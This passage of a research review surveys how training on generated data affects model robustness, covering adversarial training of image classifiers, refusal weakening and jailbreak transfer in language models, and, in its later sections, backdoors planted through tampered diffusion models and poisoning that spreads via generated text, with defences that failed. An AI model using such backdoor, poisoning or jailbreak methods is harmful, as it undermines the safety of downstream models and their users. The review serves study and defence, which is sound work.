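Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and tested how the number of generated images affects robustness. They kept the network (WRN-28-10) and the number of training steps fixed, and whenever they used generated images, 30% of each batch was real. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated pictures available | Best point in training | End of training |
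|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Adding generated pictures eliminated robust overfitting and raised the best result by up to 10 points. Longer training cannot explain the improvement, because every model trained for the same number of steps. A rise in clean accuracy alone cannot explain it either, because relative robustness rose from 0.64 to 0.70 with a million generated pictures.

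Adding generated pictures beyond the first 500,000 brought little further gain, probably because the network was too small to use them. Robust accuracy reached 70.69% with 50 million pictures and the larger WRN-70-16. Wang and colleagues describe their models as using "only generated data", meaning they added no real datasets beyond the original CIFAR-10, whose pictures still made up 20–30% of each batch.

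Generated pictures improved robust accuracy even when their quality was poor, and better pictures improved it more. When Wang and colleagues stopped the diffusion process after five steps, the pictures had a poor FID score of 35.54, but robust accuracy was 57.78%, above the 54.37% for real pictures alone. Ten steps lowered FID to 2.48 and raised robust accuracy to 62.81%. Twenty steps gave the best results on both measures, with an FID of 1.82 and a robust accuracy of 63.35%.

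Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, turned such observations into a formula. They trained networks of eight sizes on pictures from seven generator settings and fitted this equation to their loss, which combines errors on unaltered and attacked pictures:

loss = A / Nᵃ + B × (1 + FID)^q / Dᵇ + E × (1 + FID)^p

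N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last term depends on neither. Poor picture quality therefore sets a limit that extra pictures cannot overcome. This fits the idea that a mismatch between generated and real data does some lasting harm, even in adversarial training.

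Their best model trained on 300 million generated pictures and reached 74% under AutoAttack. They predict that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with perfect pictures and unlimited computing power. People in a small study also scored about 90% on attacked pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer matched its original label. Some of the remaining failures at 8/255 are therefore faults in the test.

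Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still treat the method of Wang and colleagues as the state of the art. Besides training the classifier on the diffusion model's pictures, they trained it to match some of the diffusion model's internal activations. With 50 million generated pictures, this raised the robust accuracy of a transformer network from 71.31% to 72.03%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with a different network and more pictures.

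Their ImageNet results are more informative because they compare the same networks with and without four million generated images. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, adding the images raised robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% for a ConvNeXt-B and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a ViT-B/16. Both networks had already trained on other data, but the results show that generated data can also help with images that aren't tiny.

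In the same experiment, Huang and colleagues also attacked the models under a budget that limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Generated pictures raised ConvNeXt-B's result on this test from 40.01% to 43.54% but lowered ViT-B/16's from 53.26% to 50.75%. Adversarial training protects most directly against the kind of attack used in the training, and generated pictures can evidently improve resistance to one kind while weakening resistance to another.

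According to Wang and colleagues, by 2023 every top CIFAR model on the RobustBench leaderboard that used no extra real data had trained on pictures generated by a diffusion model (DDPM).

### Compared with extra real pictures

Generated pictures can match extra real ones, but only in larger numbers. Before Gowal and colleagues published their results, the best CIFAR-10 model trained with extra real pictures, taken from 80 Million Tiny Images, had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. Their model with the same network design, trained on 100 million DDPM pictures, reached 66.10%.

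Sehwag and colleagues made a similar comparison for certified robustness, which counts a picture only if it is guaranteed that no allowed change can alter its label. An earlier method scored 58.6% without extra data and 63.8% with 500,000 extra real pictures. Sehwag and colleagues reached 66.2% with 10 million generated pictures, but that is 20 times as many, so the result does not show that a generated picture helps as much as a real one.

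### Which pictures and mixtures work best

In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Xing, Song and Cheng theoretically analysed a statistical model of adversarial training with generated data. They found that a good generator helps a great deal when the attack is strong, and that even a poor one can help somewhat. They also proposed adjusting the balance between real and generated data during training to suit the generator's quality.

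In these experiments, the best share of real pictures in each batch depended on the generator. The blurry Gaussian pictures worked best when 80% of the batch was real, while EDM pictures worked well when 20–30% was real. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that 30% worked best in a preliminary test of certified training with EDM pictures. A larger share of real pictures makes a batch more realistic but leaves less room for new ones.

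Choosing individual images carefully brings only small gains. Sehwag and colleagues started with 15 million DDPM images and kept the 10 million that were hardest to tell from real ones. This improved robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point over a random choice in most tests. Removing images with doubtful labels added another 0.1 points.

Ouyang and colleagues (2023) used contrastive-guided generation, which steers a diffusion model towards pictures that are easier to tell apart from one another. They argued that this distinguishability is critical for robustness. If they are right, the most realistic pictures may not be the most useful for training.

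It is also unclear whether generated pictures help because they are hard to classify or because they are easy. Wang and colleagues observed that accuracy on the training data fell as they added EDM pictures, and concluded that some of these are difficult to classify robustly. A simpler possible explanation is that a network cannot memorise a million pictures as easily as 50,000. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that picture quality may not be the main reason they help.

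### Training on generated pictures alone

Most of these experiments include real images in the training data. The few that don't are the most relevant to models trained mainly on generated data. Gowal and colleagues ran experiments without real images on WRN-28-10, and Sehwag and colleagues did so on ResNet-18.

| Network and generator | Real only | Generated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, DDPM | 54.44% | 58.43% | 60.73% |
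| WRN-28-10, BigGAN | 54.44% | 43.34% | 55.99% |
| ResNet-18, DDPM | 48.7% | 53.1% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-18, StyleGAN | 48.7% | 45.0% | – |

In both studies, training only on pictures generated by DDPM gave robust accuracy on real test pictures about four points higher than training on the real dataset. Models trained only on generated data are therefore not always easier to attack.

In the earlier comparison by Sehwag and colleagues, DDPM was the only one of seven generators to beat real pictures. The other six, all GANs, scored below the 48.7% achieved with real pictures.

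The comparison also favours the generators, because Sehwag and colleagues used a million generated pictures and only 50,000 real ones. Gowal and colleagues attribute DDPM's success to the number and diversity of its pictures. Neither study reports a test with 50,000 pictures of each kind, which would show whether individual DDPM pictures are as good as real ones.

The BigGAN result may help explain what goes wrong with weaker generators. Robust accuracy was about 95% on new BigGAN pictures, 51.61 points higher than on real ones, so the classifier was very hard to attack on the kind of picture it had trained on. Gowal and colleagues suggest that BigGAN pictures are easy to classify robustly because they lack diversity. Their selection method probably contributed, since they kept only the fifth of the BigGAN pictures that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently.

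This pattern could come from a simple mismatch between generated and real pictures, or from an artefact too large for the training budget to remove. In the earlier worked example, the rule trained at half the necessary budget was over 99% accurate on generated data under attack at that budget, but only 2% accurate on real data. The BigGAN result does not show which explanation is correct.

### Why these models differ from the fragile ones

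Generated pictures help in adversarial training, but models trained on them with standard methods have been fragile in tests. At least four differences between the two sets of experiments could explain this, and researchers have tested only some of them separately.

The effect of including real data has been tested most clearly. With pictures generated by DDPM, removing the real pictures lowered WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by about two points, but it remained higher than with real pictures alone. With BigGAN, it fell by nearly 13 points. Real data is therefore not essential if the generator is good, but including it protects against a poor generator. Real data also seems to help in standard training, where Singh and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on a mixture of real and generated pictures were about as robust as those trained on real pictures.

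The training objective may well matter most, because adversarial training penalises reliance on any pattern that an attack within the budget can reverse. None of these studies isolates its effect. Sehwag and colleagues used both standard and adversarial training on each generator's pictures, but they report only clean accuracy for the networks with standard training. Measuring the effect would require attacking both kinds of network, along with equivalents trained on real pictures, at a budget small enough that the networks with standard training do not score zero.

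The quantity of data also differs. Wang and colleagues showed that adding more generated pictures to adversarial training improves robustness, up to a point. But in tests by Singh and colleagues, SynViT-B was more fragile than ViT-B even though it was trained on 13 times as many pictures. Under standard training, more data evidently does not make up for the other differences.

Researchers have only partly tested how the fit between generator and task affects robustness. Most generators in the CIFAR-10 experiments were trained on the classifier's own training set, while Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from across the web. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of EDM on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated pictures, 23.40% with pictures from a version trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.30% with pictures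 from a version trained on all of ImageNet. A generator with wider training data can therefore be much more useful, although the two runs with generated pictures also used different mixing ratios.

But TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the broader generator had still learned from closely related photographs. Its task was much easier than generating a beagle from a text prompt after training on miscellaneous web pictures. A harder test would be to adversarially train a classifier on Stable Diffusion pictures alone, then evaluate it with AutoAttack on real photographs. If it were about as robust as a classifier trained on the same number of real photographs, the training objective would be the likely reason for the conflicting findings. The generator would probably explain more of the conflict if the classifier were much less robust.

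## Experiments with language models

Developers now train many language models on generated text. The image experiments are a poor guide to how these models respond to attack, because text has no perturbation budget to hold fixed. The attack is either a sentence that misleads the model into a wrong answer or a jailbreak. Researchers usually try a fixed collection of such inputs, so the success rate depends on what the collection contains.

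Premise 3 is easy to satisfy without a budget, because a prompt can imitate any style. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the model uses the generator's patterns to decide its answers (premise 2) and whether this makes it easier to attack than a model trained on human text.

Some evidence suggests that refusals depend on superficial patterns in the training data. *Mood Matters* (2026) cites a finding by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that several models answer harmful questions far more often when the questions are in the past tense. It also cites a 2025 finding that attacks can succeed more often when a harmful request resembles the harmless training examples in style. Sun and colleagues showed that each generator has a recognisable style. A model trained on generated data might therefore learn to treat requests in that style as harmless. But collections of human writing also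 have stylistic habits, so this evidence alone does not show that generated text makes models easier to attack than human text does.

Comparisons are also difficult because fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded nearly four times as often on models with ordinary pretraining. A fair test of generated text therefore compares a model trained on it with the same model trained on human text, rather than with the model before that training.

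### Word-overlap shortcuts

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested whether generated examples reinforce a shortcut that language models already tend to take. The models had to read two sentences and decide whether the second must be true if the first is (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This works for "The judge and the lawyer arrived" and "The lawyer arrived", but fails for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". HANS, a test set designed to expose such shortcuts, contains many pairs for which this shortcut fails.

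Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, to write about 1.8 million new examples in the style of MultiNLI, a standard collection for this task. They also prepared six classifiers from Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on between 0 and 391,722 original examples. They then trained each classifier further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples, either generated or original, with equal numbers of each label.

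The generated examples did contain more overlap:

| Label | Overlap in original examples | Overlap in generated examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.639% | 3.854% | 2.35 |
| Neutral | 0.053% | 0.123% | 2.32 |
| Contradiction | 0.132% | 0.241% | 1.83 |

Overlap became more common under every label, by similar proportions, so it predicted the right answer hardly any better than before. In a set with equal numbers of each label, about 90% of the overlapping original pairs would be entailments, compared with 91% of the generated ones. The largest generated set would contain more pairs that support the shortcut than an original set of the same size (about 940 compared with 400), but also more that contradict it (about 90 compared with 45).

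Zhang and Pavlick expected generated examples to raise accuracy on MultiNLI and lower it on HANS. This happened only with the classifier that had started from 20,000 original examples. The classifier that had started from all the original examples also lost accuracy on HANS, but too inconsistently to support a conclusion. In most settings, original examples helped more on HANS, or harmed less, than the same number of generated ones. The disadvantage of generated data was therefore smaller and less consistent than Zhang and Pavlick had predicted.

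They also built a biased set from the generated examples, in which the two sentences overlapped in every entailment pair and in no other pair. Training on this set pushed accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Generated data can therefore cause this weakness if a pattern in it follows the label closely enough, but the generator's ordinary output did not have a pattern that strong.

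HANS is a fixed test, and Zhang and Pavlick did not search for sentences that would fool a particular classifier. A classifier could do well on HANS and still rely on another shortcut, which an attacker might find by studying that classifier. Zhang and Pavlick also used only one generator, trained on the same MultiNLI examples as the classifiers, and they do not report repeated runs.

### Refusals after fine-tuning

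In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) included the comparison with human text needed to judge how generated data affects refusals. They took about 13,500 ordinary questions from Dolly, a collection with answers written by people, and had language models answer the same questions. For each "single-source" set, one Llama 3.1 model wrote all the answers. For each "multi-source" set, four models from different developers each answered a quarter of the questions. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on either the human answers or one of the generated sets.

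The generated answers were about three times as long as the human ones, averaging 243 tokens against 79. They also used a narrower vocabulary for their length. Schaffelder and Gatt measured this with Heaps' law, which estimates the number of distinct words in a text of n tokens:

V(n) = K × n^β

K was 12.51 and β was 0.618 for the human answers, compared with 21.19 and 0.551 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a million tokens, the formula gives about 64,000 distinct words for people and 43,000 for Llama. All twelve models had a lower β than people, so their vocabulary grew more slowly as the text got longer.

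People also repeated themselves less within an answer than the models did. On a scale where 100 means no repeated words or phrases, human answers scored 89, and the twelve models scored between 76 and 86. Longer answers have more room for repetition, which probably explains part of this gap. Human and generated answers were almost equally diverse in meaning (0.97 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1).

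Schaffelder and Gatt tested the fine-tuned models on 886 plain harmful requests. They also combined each of 40 such requests with each of 28 publicly available jailbreaks, making 1,120 harder prompts. Another copy of Llama 3.1 70B rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. A response counts as harmful if it scored 4 or 5 for harmfulness.

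| Source of the answers used for fine-tuning | Harmful responses to plain requests | Harmful responses to jailbreaks | Average quality under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.25% | 38.03% | 4.46 |
| People | 47.22% | 54.47% | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.86% | 66.28% | 4.39 |
| Four small models | 2.05% | 59.44% | 4.10 |

Training on either human or generated answers weakened the models' refusals. Human answers weakened them far more when the requests were plain, while generated answers weakened them somewhat more under jailbreaks. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that training on human answers changes a model's usual output more, and so may erase more of its safety training. Their measurements of perplexity fit this explanation. Perplexity is 1 if a model predicts every word with certainty, and higher if it predicts badly. The 8-billion-parameter model's median perplexity was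 1.32 on its own answers and 7.04 on human ones.

The model fine-tuned on human answers often complied with harmful requests but answered them badly, in one case with a list of 52 nearly identical suggestions. Schaffelder and Gatt therefore also counted responses that scored at least 4 for both harmfulness and quality, since a clear and detailed answer is usually more dangerous. Under jailbreaks, 39.4% of responses from the four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model met both conditions. The single-source version produced 36.3% of these, the multi-source version 28.9%, the original model 22.2% and the version trained on human answers 12.5%.

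Assuming each version answered the same number of prompts, about 57% of the single-source version's responses were both harmful and of good quality, compared with 46% for the multi-source version, 35% for the original model and 20% for the version trained on human answers. By this measure, the version trained on human answers was safer than the original, even though it refused jailbreaks less often. This is because its answers became so poor, much as a classifier that always outputs "cat" has perfect relative robustness.

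The single-source result is hard to explain by patterns learned from a generator, because the 8-billion-parameter model had written those answers itself. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions may be enough to weaken refusals, as fine-tuning on mathematics problems did in the study by Maini and colleagues.

Schaffelder and Gatt tested more generators with the 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of harmful responses under jailbreaks, which was 14.06% without fine-tuning and 48.39% after training on human answers.

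| Size of the generators | One generator | Four generators |
|---|---|---|
| Small (about 8–10 billion parameters) | 64.10% | 39.55% |
| Medium (70–123 billion) | 21.89% | 28.75% |
| Large (over 400 billion where known) | 30.12% | 50.81% |

Using four generators instead of one made the model less vulnerable when the generators were small, but more vulnerable when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may each handle risky requests in their own way, so a mixture of their answers gives conflicting signals. But they acknowledge that diversity alone may not be the cause, because the mixtures also combine different writing styles and different kinds of safety training. In four of the six cases, generated answers weakened refusals less than human answers did.

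These results come from one family of models and one method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might change a model more. The jailbreaks were also the same for every version, so an attacker who adapted them to a particular version could probably succeed more often.

The choice of judge may also have affected the quality scores. When Schaffelder and Gatt had Llama 3.1 70B compare pairs of news summaries, it almost never chose one written by a person. A judge with this bias may give low marks to a model that has learned to write like people. The list of 52 suggestions shows that some of the loss of quality was real, but the scores may exaggerate it.

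### Differences between training runs

Chance differences between training runs could explain some of these gaps. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how large such differences can be. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters that another group had pretrained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three models had different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, to make 150 models in all.

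Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. Chang and colleagues then compared pairs of models by how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. For prompts that succeed against one model at least nine times in ten, the third column of the table shows how often they succeed against the other. The last column shows how often the same one of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on both models.

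| What the two models share | Correlation between failure rates | Reliable prompts that carry over | Same best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Training text but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

The pretraining run affects which jailbreaks work much more than the text does. Even runs repeated with the same seed had an average correlation of only 0.844, because graphics processors introduce tiny calculation differences that grow during training.

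In these tests, a stand-in model trained on the same text as the target was only slightly more similar to it than one trained on different text. This is some evidence against the stronger version of the claim, that an attacker benefits from knowing what data the developer used. However, the 25 collections differ in their sources and filtering, and the study did not compare generated with human text. Training on text from a single generator might leave more distinctive weaknesses.

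The training data matters more for how often a model fails overall. It accounted for 49% of the variation between models in their average failure rate, while the pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. But one model's failure rate is still a poor estimate of the average for its collection of training data. The standard error was 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between collections. When Chang and colleagues ranked two collections using one model from each, they got the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per collection reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

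These figures give a rough guide to other experiments. If two models each have a standard error of 3.44 points, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. A gap of less than about 10 points between two separately pretrained models could therefore easily be due to chance.

All of Schaffelder and Gatt's versions of the 8-billion-parameter model share a pretraining run, which removes some of this variation. If only the 19% from safety training applies, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 3 points. Under jailbreaks, the multi-source version gave harmful responses 5 points more often than the version trained on human answers, a difference that could be due to chance. On plain requests, the gap between versions trained on human and generated answers was over 40 points, which is far too large to be due to chance. This calculation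 is approximate because Schaffelder and Gatt used larger models, a different kind of fine-tuning and a different judge.

Sharing a pretraining run also has a disadvantage, because another run of Llama 3.1 might respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Zhang and Pavlick's results may have a similar limitation. Chang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained with different seeds can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar data, so a drop on HANS from one starting point may not occur from another.

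Chang and colleagues used an automatic judge that missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after they corrected it using human labels. But the judge's errors do not seem to explain the main result. In 1,200 responses labelled by people, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs on the same text. It is not known whether the differences between runs are as large in models with many more than 1 billion parameters.

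### Models pretrained on generated text

A generator's patterns might matter more in pretraining, when a model learns most of what it knows about language, than in fine-tuning, which adds only a little training to a finished model. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known test case. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose pretraining mixture was 40% generated text, 15% web pages rewritten by a model and 15% ordinary web pages. The rest was code, some of it generated, and material such as academic papers and books.

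Testing Phi-4 against another company's model would not isolate the effect of this mixture, because the two would also differ in design and safety training. Abdin and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by training two experimental models of 13 billion parameters without ordinary web text. One was trained only on generated text, and the other on equal shares of generated text and rewritten web pages. They compared both with an earlier Phi model trained on web and generated text.

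The first model scored 12.1 points higher on a programming test but 14.8 points lower on a test of factual knowledge. Adding rewritten pages reduced the drop on the factual test to 7.7 points. Abdin and colleagues report that models trained only on generated text hallucinated more. These results concern ability and accuracy, so they do not show whether the models were easier to attack. Both models had also seen each source more than 20 times, and their generated text included sources that the earlier model had not used.

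Maini and colleagues tested whether changes to pretraining data affect a model's resistance to harmful requests. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures, gave them the same safety training and then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Success rate of harmful requests |
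|---|---|
| Unfiltered collection | 38.8% |
| Only the safest part of the collection | 43.8% |
| Safest part and generated rewrites of less safe pages | 33.6% |
| The above and generated refusals | 25.1% |
| The above and generated moral lessons | 20.0% |

The rewrites explained why the original material was sensitive or harmful. The refusals were conversations in which an assistant declined a harmful request, and the moral lessons were educational articles made from such conversations.

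Adding all three kinds of generated text cut the attack success rate by almost half compared with the unfiltered collection. This is strong evidence that generated text doesn't always make a language model easier to attack. But each step also changed what the text was about, so the benefit probably came from lessons in how to handle harmful material, which people could also have written. The unfiltered collection also contained generated text, since it included the textbooks and articles in Cosmopedia.

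Some of the individual steps also had effects too small to be reliable. Keeping only the safest pages raised the success rate by 5 points. Maini and colleagues attribute this rise to the model never having seen unsafe material, but by Chang and colleagues' rough guide, a gap of that size between two single models could be chance. The total fall of 18.8 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

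None of these comparisons isolates the effect of generated text in pretraining. A better test would match human and generated documents on subject and length and train several models on each kind. It would give all the models the same safety training, then test them with the same jailbreaks and with attacks adapted to each model. PleIAs's models, which were trained only on generated text, could serve as one side of the comparison, but someone would still have to train matching models on human text.

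Training on generated attacks can also strengthen a model's refusals. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, a method that generates varied prompts aimed at a model's weaknesses. It produced 1,500 prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B. Fine-tuning the model on prompts from this set greatly improved its resistance to such attacks and reduced its helpfulness by only 0.5%. Adversarial training produces similar gains in image classifiers.

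## Attacks that make use of the generator

Generators can help developers strengthen a model, but attackers can use them too. An attacker who can tamper with the generator can plant a pattern to exploit later, while one who only knows which generator the developer used must rely on exploitable patterns it leaves by accident. Researchers have shown that planted patterns work, but the evidence on accidental ones is limited and indirect.

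### Transferring attacks from a stand-in model

Knowing the generator should help an attacker mainly in transfer attacks, because the attacker can train a stand-in model on similar pictures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the strict form of these attacks, in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while building the adversarial examples.

In the earlier worked example, a well-matched stand-in could make an attack on the rule learned from generated data much more effective. A stand-in trained on real data ignores feature B, the artefact, so an attack built on it would change only feature A. Changing A by 0.1 lowers the target's accuracy on real pictures from 58% to just 57%. A stand-in trained on the same generator's output would also use B, so an attack built on it would change both features and make the target almost always wrong. A stand-in trained on another generator's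 output would help only if that generator left a similar artefact.

In real networks, an attacker who uses the same generator might gain only a small advantage. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) links the transfer of attacks between models to the suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that vulnerability is a property of the dataset, because models trained on the same data learn the same non-robust features. That would favour an attacker who shares the generator, but attacks also transfer between models trained on different data.

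A close copy of the target is not always the best stand-in either. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), attacks built on undertrained networks beat the best earlier method by seven to ten percentage points, and a stand-in with the target's own architecture and training procedure was not the most effective one.

Chance also affects how often an attack succeeds. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two stand-ins with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Their attacks fooled 100 target models at noticeably different rates.

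A direct test of the stronger claim would therefore need several stand-ins for each source of training pictures. A search found no published test in which attacker and target share a generator, though one may exist.

The nearest evidence on generators comes from detectors of generated pictures, which are built to rely on the traces generators leave. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trained an attack on pictures from some generators and tested it on pictures from another. In most cases the attack still substantially reduced the share of generated pictures that the detector caught, so the attacker did not need to know the exact generator. However, the attack disguised generated pictures instead of altering real ones. It was also trained against the detector itself, so the result does not show how well attacks would transfer from a stand-in.

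The jailbreak comparison by Chang and colleagues in the previous section also suggests that sharing training data helps an attacker only slightly.

### Attacks developed on rendered data

An attacker can also build a stand-in from computer graphics. Zarei, Ward and colleagues (2023) did this with adversarial patches in *Fake it till you break it*. An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers part of a picture and can change the pixels there by any amount.

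Zarei and colleagues rendered pictures of pedestrians and vehicles with a tool built on the game engine Unreal Engine. They trained object detectors on these pictures and optimised patches against those detectors. They then placed the patches in real pictures and tested them on detectors trained on three datasets of real pictures, MSCOCO, VIRAT and VisDrone. They argue that developing attacks in simulation could give attackers many more opportunities.

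The study bears only indirectly on the claim about generators, because its patches were trained on rendered pictures and its targets on real ones. A patch that works in this setting must exploit something that rendered and real pictures have in common, whereas the stronger version of the claim requires a weakness that the target acquired from its generator.

Patches also transfer between detectors that were trained without any rendered data. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), patches optimised on detectors trained on one collection of real photographs also worked on detectors trained on another. A patch that works in a digital test may not work on a real street. *REAP* (2023) tested patches on more than 14,000 traffic signs in real photographs, with realistic lighting and viewing angles, and found that success in simpler simulations did not predict success under these conditions.

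*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) uses a similar design for radar, with stand-ins trained on simulated images and targets trained on measured ones. It compares the directions of their gradients on 1,345 matched pairs of images, since an attack is more likely to transfer between models whose gradients point in similar directions. Here too, the targets were not trained on the simulated images.

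### Triggers planted in an image generator

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger, such as a faint pattern, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a tampered diffusion model can pass a backdoor to classifiers trained on its pictures. The tampered model added a trigger to its pictures of one class and generated the other classes normally. Every picture still matched its label, so checking the labels would not have exposed the attack. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, then added the trigger to real test pictures.

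The table shows how often the classifiers then chose the attacker's class. The ranges cover five triggers on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Tampered generator | Trigger success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with an untampered generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trigger in all the target-class pictures it learned from | 63.3–99.6% | 94.2–94.4% | 94.5% |
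| CIFAR-10, trigger in half of them | 14.1–76.3% | 94.2–94.6% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet-10, generator trained from scratch | 51.6–66.8% | 84.4–85.6% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-10, Stable Diffusion 1.5 after fine-tuning | 46.5–63.7% | 84.8–85.2% | 86.5% |

A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have little reason to be suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers were slightly more accurate than one trained without generated pictures, which scored 93.8%.

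Simple triggers survived well in the generator's output, but those that depended on fine detail lost much of their effect. This fits the finding by You and colleagues that generators reproduce broad shapes better than fine detail. Plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion achieved a success rate of only 2.5%, and Lu and colleagues had to change the method to reach 46.5% with a similar trigger. The 2.5% rate also suggests that such a pattern rarely misleads a classifier that has not learned the backdoor.

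Lu and colleagues tested two defences on classifiers trained with the fine-tuned generator, and both failed. Fine-Pruning removes parts of the network that are rarely active on normal pictures, but no amount of pruning disabled the trigger while keeping accuracy high. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change that pushes any picture towards one label, and it did not flag the classifiers.

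These results show that premises 2 and 3 can both hold in a real network. The classifiers learned a pattern that correlated with the label in generated pictures, and adding that pattern to a real picture changed how they classified it. The weakness remained even though half of the training pictures were real, as it did with the mixed data in the worked example.

In the backdoor study, however, someone planted the pattern deliberately, chose it for its effect and confined it to one class. The traces that an ordinary generator leaves by accident need not have that effect or be confined to one class. The mixed CLIP models that Singh and colleagues tested showed no sign of a comparable weakness. The backdoor study therefore shows a supply-chain risk, since a developer who downloads a generator has to trust its supplier, but it does not show that ordinary generated data makes a classifier easier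 to attack. Several of the triggers also changed pixels by more than the usual limit of 8/255, so their success rates are not comparable with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

An attacker might control only part of the generator's training data. In *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*, Rudavskyy and Miri (2022) altered 10% or 20% of the training pictures for four kinds of GAN. They repeated each experiment 50 times and counted an attack as successful only if it harmed picture quality clearly more than unoptimised bogus pictures did. The attack succeeded in 13 of 32 settings, and eight of those successes were with the same kind of GAN. They did not train classifiers on the GANs' output, so the study does not show whether the damage makes later models easier to attack.

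### Poisoned text that spreads through a generator

Poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked whether poisoned content can pass from one language model to another through generated text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned, gave it ordinary questions, and counted how many of its answers contained the poisoned content. The content included praise for a politician, a false mathematical claim, a biased recommendation and several kinds of backdoor.

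Existing attacks hardly spread. The poisoned model often behaved as the attacker wanted when a question was about the targeted topic or contained the trigger, but the attacker's content appeared in at most 1.1% of its answers to ordinary questions.

Training on generated text can filter out some of the poison that the generator absorbed, because ordinary questions seldom touch the poisoned topic. In the collections that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% of questions did. If a developer asked the generator a million such questions, no more than about 2,400 could prompt it to produce the poisoned content. Adding more poison to the generator's training data would not change this number, because the attacker does not control the developer's questions.

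Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that makes the generator include the content in answers to unrelated questions. Their most infectious versions put it in 62% to 88% of answers, depending on the content. Versions disguised to fit the surrounding text reached 14% to 58%. For backdoors, the figures ranged from 22% to 67%, compared with less than 0.5% for existing methods. Liang and colleagues report that attacks on models trained on this text succeeded about as often as attacks on the poisoned generator.

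The adapted attack has drawbacks. Many of the backdoors worked less reliably in the generator, although combining the old and new methods largely restored their reliability. Content that turns up in most answers should also be easy for a developer to notice by reading a sample.

As a defence, Liang and colleagues tried a filter that detects sudden jumps in how unpredictable a text is. It caught 87.2% of poisoned training examples when the content was inserted at random points, but only 29.2% when the attacker chose the insertion points and disguised the content. In both cases it flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

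### Traits hidden in generated data

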